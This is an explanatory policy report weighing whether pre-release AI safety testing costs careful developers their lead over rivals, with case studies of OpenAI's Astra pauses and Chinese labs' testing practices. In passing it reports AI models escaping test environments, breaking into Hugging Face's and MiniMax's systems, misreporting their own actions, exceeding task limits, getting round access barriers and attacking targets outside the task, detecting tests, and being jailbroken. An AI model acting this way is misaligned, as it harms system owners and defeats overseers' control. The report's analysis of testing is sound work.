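# Do Safety Evaluations Slow Responsible AI Developers While Adversaries Skip Them?

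## The argument and its premises

Several companies that build advanced AI test each new model before public release for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some hold a model back or limit what users may do with it when the results are bad. Other developers publish little or no testing, and most testing is voluntary. Some American executives and officials argue that this imbalance makes testing self-defeating, because careful companies lose time that careless or hostile ones use to catch up.

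Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the case at length in August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that even a two-month advantage is very valuable, because competitors copy innovations within months and customers want the best model they can get. A policy that slows American releases "even by a month" could therefore put American leadership at significant risk, and with it the spread of democratic values, prosperity and security. Zuckerberg thinks that falling behind would almost certainly be a bigger and longer-lasting security problem than any particular danger the country faces while developing AI.

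Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was blunter, saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In April 2026 he had estimated the American lead over China at three to six months, according to Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By that estimate, a one-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead if it shortened the lead by a full month.

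Zuckerberg objects to a fixed review period, not to testing. The essay gives Meta's independent directors the power to approve safety criteria for each release, and it concedes that taking more time may be safer where the American lead is longer than a few months. Zuckerberg would have companies give the government training checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that officials can start patching weak systems before the model is finished. According to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls* (2026), he said in September that Meta had voluntarily delayed its model Muse for months, though he still opposed an industry-wide slowdown. The delay doesn't strictly contradict his warning, which was about policies that bind every American company. But unless Meta had no lead to lose, its choice makes it harder to believe that a single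 month is usually decisive.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering medical questions. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests a model's dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards before the public can use it. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and checks on account holders. Filters and account checks work only while the developer controls access. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control by publishing the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it, including by removing the refusals. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta plans to publish the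 weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market.

The US government's role in testing dates to August 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute, which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive. But testing continued, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's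 *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). On May 5, 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* presented the May agreements as a sharp change from a policy of innovation without guardrails to beat China. Officials' statements probably changed more than the testing did, since CAISI had been evaluating models all along, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In June an executive order asked companies to share previews of powerful models with the government before release. Meta had still not signed a testing agreement late that month, and *We hope to sign the agreement soon*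 (Hale, 2026) described White House pressure on it to do so. In September President Trump officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence", as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reported, and CAISI has since been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses the older name, which appears on the agreements, for the whole period. By November CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about its independence.

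### Four premises

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Testing costs careful developers time and money.
2. Rivals and adversaries do not pay that cost.
3. The cost shrinks a lead that matters for security.
4. So unilateral caution leaves the world less safe.

Here, "rival" means a commercial competitor, foreign or domestic, and "adversary" means a hostile state, armed force, criminal group or individual. The last step is a conclusion rather than a premise, and it follows only if the security lost with the shorter lead outweighs the harm that the caution prevents. The argument usually leaves this comparison unstated.

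Safety tests can cost little money and still delay a release. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a large company would spend about $25 million on tests for dangerous abilities, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6. That is a thousandth of the training cost, or less. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, had already argued that testing is relatively too cheap to slow innovation. These estimates come from people who favour testing, and they mostly concern money. The Astral Codex Ten piece also reports that, according to people inside AI companies, the larger burden would be complexity and staff. A record of finished models sitting idle while testers work would confirm the premise. Evidence that tests run alongside training or other release work, and add no days, would refute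 its most important part, which is the delay. Some testers say they now get far less time before a release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). If that is general, the delay is shrinking, though the tests can presumably find less as well.

Whether other developers avoid this burden is a factual question, but people who make the argument tend to assume the answer, particularly about Chinese developers. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. This is some evidence against a simple split between one careful company and careless rivals, but it is weak because a framework is only a promise. Test results for particular models would be stronger evidence, as would proof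 that a developer released a model without testing it. Rivals may also carry other burdens, such as their own government's rules, which would count against the premise too.

The claim about the lead depends on which kind of delay testing causes. A release delay is the time between finishing a model and offering it to the public. A development delay is the time before the developer can build its next, more capable model. If a company trains the next model while the finished one waits, a month of testing delays sales by a month but doesn't slow research. A rival that learns mainly by copying released models has to wait as well. The premise therefore needs evidence either that testing delays later models while the rival keeps its pace, or that security depends on which models are publicly available. It also needs the lead to matter. Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny this in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*,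 arguing that the contest with China is not a race and is not worth running, and if they are right, the length of the delay hardly matters.

The conclusion would gain support from cases in which a careful developer held back, a careless one took its place and harm followed, or in which competitors cut their own testing to keep up. Dangers that testers found and developers then fixed would count against it, and there is already a little evidence of this. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would have given such help, so the safeguards may have prevented no harm. Bengio and colleagues also find that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use, so tests can miss dangerous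 abilities. Unreliable tests lower the value of caution and so make the conclusion easier to support.

The word "unilateral" matters here because many people inside the leading companies accept something close to the first three premises and conclude that restraint should bind everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", and Axios found executives and researchers asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose limits across the field. Zuckerberg holds that each company must make its own technology safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Believing that there is a race therefore doesn't settle how to respond to it. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Max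 Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, blames the companies for the problem because they stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

### Four practices under one name

People who say that "safety testing" slows a company down may have any of four things in mind, and the bills are quite different.

- Measuring a model means finding out what it can do. It takes staff, computing power and access to the model, and it changes nothing in the model itself.
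- Adding safeguards takes engineering work, and it costs legitimate users something whenever the model wrongly refuses them.
- Restricting who gets a model costs the developer sales, and it costs the people shut out whatever they would have done with it.
- Deliberately slowing development means training the next model later, or with less effort, than the company could.

Measuring a model's abilities and safeguarding it are separate tasks, though they are easy to confuse because the same teams often do both. NIST explains that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards have been reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see the underlying abilities. A company could measure a model thoroughly and publish the results without adding any protection, or add filters without having measured anything.

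Zuckerberg objects most sharply to restricting access. In his essay, he argues that spreading cybersecurity skill widely gets the many small, neglected systems repaired, and that withholding abilities from individuals concentrates power. These are serious points about who receives a model, but they don't bear on whether the developer should evaluate it first.

Of the four, only slowing development delays the next model by design. The others can delay it as a side effect if they tie up researchers or computers that the next model needs. OpenAI slowed development in 2026 by pausing parts of its frontier work after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened during safety testing, before any release, so measuring a model can itself be hazardous, and holding back a release would not have prevented this incident.

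Bessent's remark was about pausing, Zuckerberg's month was about releases, and the thousandth-of-the-cost estimate is about measuring. The estimate therefore doesn't answer Bessent, whose remark isn't an argument against measuring. In much of the public dispute, each side is similarly correct about a different practice.

### Four kinds of other side

The phrase "others will not wait" is just as vague. It can refer to less cautious companies in the same country, foreign commercial laboratories, states and their armed forces, or criminals who use modified open-weight models.

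The domestic version of the argument, which rarely features in speeches about China, is that cautious American companies lose ground to reckless American ones. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that investors may prefer reckless companies, which put more of their money into computing power, and that cautious ones may turn down lucrative contracts. The reckless companies then grow faster and release more capable models with weaker protection. The harm in this case is that a less careful company leads the industry, even though the country loses no ground. Government policy can also widen the gap between companies. In August 2026 the administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary tests, according to two sources cited in Aaj News' *Zuckerberg urges US to ease AI rules*.

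Armed forces can use models that never go on sale, so public release dates are weak evidence of what they have. Delaying a release also need not deprive the developer's own government of anything if it gets the model early. The CAISI agreements already allow evaluation before release, including in classified settings, though evaluating a model does not amount to putting it to use. Zuckerberg's checkpoint proposal would go further and let the government use unfinished models for defence.

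Governments treat states and criminals as separate problems. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that American and Chinese officials discussed a protocol in May 2026 to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent still treated China as a competitor that week, saying that keeping the lead over it was "of utmost importance".

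Suppose a careful American developer finishes a model and tests it for a month before release, while a Chinese commercial laboratory is three months behind, the low end of Bessent's range. If the Chinese laboratory releases its own model as soon as it is finished, without testing, the gap between the two companies' public models narrows to two months. In this example the first two premises hold, and the third may hold, depending on whether a lead in public models matters for security.

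Suppose the adversary is instead a criminal group running an open-weight model whose refusals it has removed. The group does no safety testing, so the second premise clearly holds. But it isn't developing a competing model, and the American company's month of testing doesn't improve the copy the group has already downloaded. The delay could help the group indirectly if network defenders have to use older tools for another month, though the developer can avoid most of that by giving defenders the model early. The group would gain far more if a developer, careful or not, published the weights of a stronger model.

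## What pre-release testing costs a developer

How much testing slows a careful developer depends on how much of it has to wait for a finished model. Most of the preparation can be done earlier, but the final tests and any repairs that follow from them have to wait. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is a good example because the company published a fair amount about what it tested and paused before the release, and how long the pauses lasted.

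### From the choice of risks to the system card

A developer first has to choose which dangers to test for and how much of a dangerous ability is too much. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Rules like these take experts' time to write, but a company can reuse them for many models. OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. It overlaps in places with the Preparedness Framework, so some paperwork is presumably duplicated, but neither the rules nor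 the paperwork has to delay a model's release.

Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or it may only have needed the right software tools, a better prompt or a few more attempts. A determined attacker would supply all of these, so testers must too, and the repeated runs use computing power.

Developers also need tests that are hard enough. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model turns known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Specialists also tested the model on a hardened browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

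A developer can build such test sets while the model is still training and try them on checkpoints, which gives early warning. By August 7, nearly four weeks before the release, OpenAI was already saying that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But some tests are better built after training has ended, because the model cannot have trained on them. OpenAI did this for at least two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Checkpoint results also don't establish what the final version can do.

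Testers also have to examine the model both with and without its safeguards, as Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Even if a model refuses every dangerous request, somebody could still use any dangerous abilities it has by stealing its weights or finding a way round the refusals. A model may also be safe to release without refusing anything if it can't do much harm. A version without safeguards may not exist, since developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse in the same stage. They then have to build a "helpful-only" version just for testing, which requires extra training as well as extra measurements.

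Testing the safeguards is probably the hardest part to run in parallel, because every repair changes the thing under test. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a whole range of requests. OpenAI says it fixed the problem before launch, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the institute could not properly verify the final version. Testers have to attack the model again to confirm a repair, and each round adds days unless something else is already holding up the release. OpenAI now uses other models to generate many of the attacks, which saves experts' time but uses more computing.

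Outside testers usually start near the end of development. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some get no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 business days. Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, and the UK institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Twenty business days is four weeks, so testing for that long would take up the whole month that Zuckerberg worries about if the developer had nothing else left to do. Testing also takes up employees' time, because they have to oversee the testers and set up secure access for them. Charnock and colleagues think that standard terms and a single contact for evaluators would reduce this work.

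At OpenAI, a model and its safeguards must now pass one review before employees outside research can use them and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Astra had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits, before OpenAI's staff could use it widely as a coding agent. A week's delay in public release need not slow development, but a week's delay in internal use can if engineers would have used the model to help build its successor.

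The system card need not delay a release. OpenAI published Astra's on the day of release and corrected it afterwards, including the scores on a medical test that the company had misconfigured. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), critics accused the company in 2025 of publishing such reports late, which suggests that at least some releases didn't wait for the reports.

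A developer pays for a test once per model, but monitoring costs continue for as long as customers use the model. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses outside tools, at what the company calls "significant compute cost".

### Days and dollars

Developers have sometimes kept the cost down by testing for less time. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months for GPT-4, released in 2023, to days for its later model o3. Automation may account for some of the reduction, but outside testers still need time to design new tests and investigate odd results.

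The evaluators who complained to Axios in July 2026 that they now had days instead of weeks also said that testers often share a single connection to the model. Their use of it is capped, so they can't run large tests even in the days they have. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the short windows and limited access to the voluntary nature of the arrangement. "You have to stay on their good side," Chan said of the companies.

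Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators were still more likely to get days than weeks, although some recent evaluations had longer windows. People who want more time and access have an obvious reason to complain, but if the finding is right, outside testing is unlikely to explain a month's delay. Either the developers' own tests and repairs take up that time, or the month is a worry about rules that don't exist yet.

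Evaluators also face high costs. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on serious unpublished flaws known as zero-days. EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20, the size of OpenAI's new V8 test, would cost $1 million to $2 million.

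This testing would cost about $1 million to $2 million, or 4% to 8% of the $25 million that Astral Codex Ten estimated for all of a large company's tests for dangerous abilities. A frontier developer could easily pay that, but a small evaluator probably couldn't, so the price mostly affects who can do the testing. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would be cheaper for the tester but considerably worse for the owners of any systems in which it found flaws.

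OpenAI puts no price on Astra's tests or safeguards in *Path to Astra*. The costs it reports there are delays and inconvenience to users.

Evaluations may also move earlier, to a point where delay matters more. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, and that public release is "no longer the important barrier". Testing during training would relieve some of the pressure in the final weeks before release. But if a developer has to stop a training run whenever a test goes badly, testing would delay development instead of release.

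### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case of pre-release tests stopping a product. The company had planned to launch the model in October, but confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

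吕 (2026) reported in *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the model had got worse on two tests. It did not always accurately report what it had done. It also sometimes went beyond the limits of a task without the user's permission, and tried to use outside tools even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. The upgrade was meant to let the model finish complex jobs with less supervision, and these faults made it poorly suited to that.

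OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it replaced the cancelled model, customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade than OpenAI had intended. They had alternatives, since Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, the day OpenAI confirmed the cancellation.

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI acknowledged in general terms that demanding stronger evidence of safety slows its releases, though it said this also makes the company more confident about going ahead. A leading developer therefore agrees with the first premise, at least on release delay. The table also includes work that OpenAI held back during development.

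| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July breach of Hugging Face | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | To secure its training systems |
| Until August 28 | A large training run for future versions of Astra | To meet new safety and security requirements |
| August, until September 3 | The release of Astra | Tests pointed to critical cyber abilities, and safeguards needed strengthening |
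| September 20 to October 1 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| From September 28 | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests |

The two general pauses total about 25 days. Both began because OpenAI had failed to contain its models, not because a finished model had failed its pre-release evaluation. Its models broke out during a test in July, and in September its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI would have needed to fix these failures even if it had no plans to release anything.

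But test results did slow some development. The August warning about Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, cites that preliminary evidence alongside the Hugging Face breach. So testing a model can delay development, not just release, when the developer has promised to protect its own research once a model becomes dangerous enough.

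OpenAI lost less than 25 days' work to the pauses. According to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), the company continued smaller-scale work after the first pause and moved resources into safety. Some of the safety work, such as better monitoring, should carry over to later models.

OpenAI says that pausing training of its most capable models for nearly two weeks carried a competitive cost, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI made the claim in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post that also asked for shared safety standards, so it had a reason to stress what a company loses by acting alone. The claim may still be right, since a pause that long must have set OpenAI back somewhat, but how much ground it lost to any particular rival is harder to say.

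The delay is hard to treat as a standard result of testing. In August, days before OpenAI announced its slowdown, Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough to make one unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic may have been better prepared or less cautious. Either way, both companies test their models but chose different schedules, so the time lost seems to depend heavily on what the tests find and how secure the company was beforehand.

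### What a developer gets back

A developer has to weigh these costs against the failures that testing prevents, which are hard to count because they don't happen. Testing pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents is larger than its cost. If a bad failure would cost a company $2.5 billion in damages, repairs and lost business, then $25 million of testing breaks even if it lowers the chance of that failure by one percentage point. If the tests also delay the release and the company loses $100 million in sales, they have to lower the chance by five points to break even. All these numbers except the $25 million are invented, but they show why companies complain far more about delay than about the bill for the tests.

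Some of the benefit of testing is ordinary quality control. In workplace tests that OpenAI made deliberately tricky, Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, made unauthorised transactions, such as purchases the user had not approved, at a rate of 38%. Astra's rate was 6.8%. When the models had the default instructions about asking for confirmation, the rates were 7.4% for Sol and 4.3% for Astra. A business that lets an agent place orders might well switch to another provider after a few bad ones. Training produced the improvement, but OpenAI needed tests to know that the training had worked.

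An extra week of testing is worth more to the developer of an open-weight model, who can't withdraw it once people have downloaded it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI postponed its first openly available model in recent years for a second time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," according to Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*.

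Pre-release testing can lead to lawsuits as well as help avoid them. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, and the state wants a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reports. More testing in the same insecure environments might have produced more incidents. OpenAI wasn't the only company with this problem. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. The cost of testing therefore includes a secure place to do it, which will probably account for a growing share as models become better at breaking out.

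The developer's own finances also don't reflect most of the harm to other people. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss unless a court makes the developer pay. So a company that tests only as much as its own finances justify will test too little from the public's point of view, even if it has no competitors.

### Does safety training make a model less useful?

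Training a model to refuse harmful requests and respect limits might also make it worse at other tasks, and that loss would last longer than any delay from testing. Researchers call it an alignment tax. If it were large, careful developers would have weaker products however quickly they tested them.

Recent measurements are encouraging, though they don't isolate the effect. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. On HealthBench Professional, a test of clinicians' medical work, Astra scored 64.7 to Sol's 60.5, adjusted for answer length. It also made substantially fewer factual errors in conversations where users had caught earlier models making mistakes.

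But Astra is a newer and more capable model, and general progress could hide a loss from safety training. It would be better to compare two versions of one model, with and without safety training, on tasks unrelated to danger. Developers who build a helpful-only version for their safety tests already have most of what they need to do this. Until they routinely publish such comparisons, it is reasonable to conclude that any loss from Astra's safety training was smaller than the gains from one generation of progress, at least on these tests.

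With agents, the conflict between safety and usefulness is more direct. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. Many customers want persistence from an agent, but it also makes the agent look for ways around restrictions.

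In one OpenAI test, a model doing office work runs into a barrier, such as a message denying it access to a file. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra did so in 19%. A user might have preferred Sol if someone had locked the file by mistake, but its extra persistence was a fault if the lock was there for a reason.

OpenAI planted easier targets outside the assigned task in a selection of extremely difficult hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of cases. A tester who counted any captured target as a success would have scored Sol far higher. Some of the ability that safety training appears to remove is probably the ability to capture targets outside the assigned task, and customers wouldn't miss much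 of it.

The losses users notice are more likely to come from the filters and monitors around the model. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that its checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A user of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but if a business has built the model into its own software, the task stops. OpenAI said this is more friction than it ultimately wants and plans to adjust the checks, which should be easier than retraining the model.

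Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 cybersecurity safeguards that it had previously kept for stronger models. These limit high-risk requests and pass some tasks to a different model. 吕 reports that the company kept the price the same and says the new model generates text at least 30% faster than the previous version. Most customers got a faster model along with the extra safeguards, though people whose legitimate work looks risky may still get worse service.

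## What rival developers test and what they leave untested

Testing puts a careful developer at a disadvantage only if its rivals don't test too. American executives who say testing slows them down usually have Chinese companies in mind. The best count of what those companies publish comes from SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), MiniMax and StepFun. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to 31 of the models, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Nine models, or 1.1%, had a result by the day of launch. For 813, the firm found no safety disclosure.

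By subtraction, 13 releases came with some safety disclosure but no result for that particular model. Of the 31 results, 22 appeared after launch, so no one outside the company could use them to object before the release.

The count probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. It averages about 95 releases per company, more than one a month for nearly six years, so most of these can't have been new frontier models. Many were presumably small or specialised versions of a larger model, and the oldest came out when no model could do much harm. A count of flagship models since 2024 would be fairer and would probably give a higher figure, but it would have to be much higher to match OpenAI's practice with Astra, whose system card came out on the day of release.

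### Testing without publishing

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so it would have missed any tests that companies kept private. Some Chinese models do go through tests whose results never appear under their names. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, was publishing new results from its safety benchmark every quarter. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tested seven language models and nine multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. One of them was DeepSeek's. The testers tried attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads. But CAICT doesn't say publicly which company got which score, so SemiAnalysis could not have matched these results to a model.

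ChinAI's overall assessment of Chinese safety benchmarking was not very favorable. It reported that the scope of CAICT's updates was shrinking and that SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese benchmark, had added no new models since January 2024.

The second premise concerns the time and money that testing takes, and a company that tests in private has already spent both. By not publishing, it saves only the work of writing a report. The low publication rate is therefore weak evidence that Chinese developers are faster because they skip tests. It is better evidence that the public is less safe, because outsiders can't check a private test and a company with bad results can release the model anyway. Private testing also seems unlikely to explain most of the 813. A company that had tested thoroughly and got good results would have a good reason to tell its foreign customers, so many of these models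 probably did go out with little testing for dangerous abilities.

SemiAnalysis' review didn't cover American companies, so it is hard to say how much worse 3.6% is than the American figure. A fair American count would have to include every small model from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and would surely fall well short of 100%.

The nearest substitute is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies. It found a substantial gap between the top three, all American (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and a lower tier of three Chinese companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) and two American ones (xAI and Meta). All five in the lower tier had major gaps in their risk assessment disclosures, safety frameworks and whistleblowing policies. These grades fit the domestic version of the argument, about careful and reckless American companies, at least as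 well as the version about China.

Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks by the time of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute still thought the American companies' frameworks had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear rule about who makes the decision. The institute campaigns for stricter rules and is likely to grade strictly, but it has no obvious reason to grade one country's companies more strictly than the other's.

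### The autumn of 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting in the middle of September, and several of the nine companies changed their practice soon afterwards.

Tencent announced its model Hy4 on November 4 and promised to publish the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). The 81-page system card included outside evaluations of frontier risks. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that no other major Chinese AI company had published such evaluations before. SemiAnalysis might have counted the card as late because it followed the announcement, but for an open-weight model the more important deadline is the day the weights are released.

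Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to reduce the risk of misuse. Tencent describes the data it did use as defensive. In an open-weight model, this should be more durable than a trained refusal, which users can remove. If the model never learned to attack networks, removing its refusals would expose less ability to do so, although someone with enough data and computing power could still teach it. Finding a flaw and fixing it require much the same knowledge, so limiting the data may also make Hy4 less useful to defenders.

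Thorbecke reports that Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Zhipu carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages. Alibaba announced new guardrails for its latest flagship and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba can charge for a closed model, so safety may not have been its only reason for withholding that version.

MiniMax reported the most alarming results. Its M4 model broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known break, found many serious unknown flaws in widely used code, and combined flaws to escape its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. The company then strengthened those systems and restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version, which it will offer only to a limited set of approved Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026) in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security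 measures, including delaying release of parameters*. Ma writes for the state-run Global Times, and reports of such abilities also promote the model. But if the account is right, MiniMax tested M4 and held some abilities back because of what it found, which is evidence against the second premise, that adversaries skip safety evaluations. American officials may not be reassured, since Chinese institutions will get abilities that are withheld from criminals and foreigners.

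DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on December 3. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available and puts it in one of three tiers, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

| Tier | The new model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
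|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and a committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A committee's approval and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red line |

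Before publishing any model's weights, DeepSeek tests the model without the filters used on its website and developer service, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. Releasing the weights also requires a separate approval from the one for offering the model as a service, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

The tiers rest on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing models already make possible. This is a sensible measure, because holding back a model that is weaker than one already free to download protects hardly anyone. But the standard shifts whenever another developer releases a stronger model. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the leading closed models score 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 65. DeepSeek's model falls into L2 and needs the committee's approval.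 If Moonshot then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops into L1, though it is no less dangerous than before. A group of companies that all used this rule could end up releasing much more dangerous models in small steps, because each release would reduce the marginal risk of the next.

The committee has at least seven members, all from DeepSeek's management and teams such as security, legal affairs and product. It invites outside experts when it thinks it needs them. As 刘 points out, we don't yet know whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. The same doubt applies to American safety frameworks.

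These companies now accept several of the same disadvantages as careful American developers: weaker hacking ability, slower release of weights, and fewer people with access to the strongest version. So the second premise described Chinese developers better in 2024 than it does at the end of 2026. How much better is uncertain, because the new evidence covers less than three months, much of it comes from the companies themselves, and it does not include ByteDance, one of the largest of the nine. Repeating SemiAnalysis' count in a year would be more useful than another round of policies.

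### What Chinese law requires before a launch

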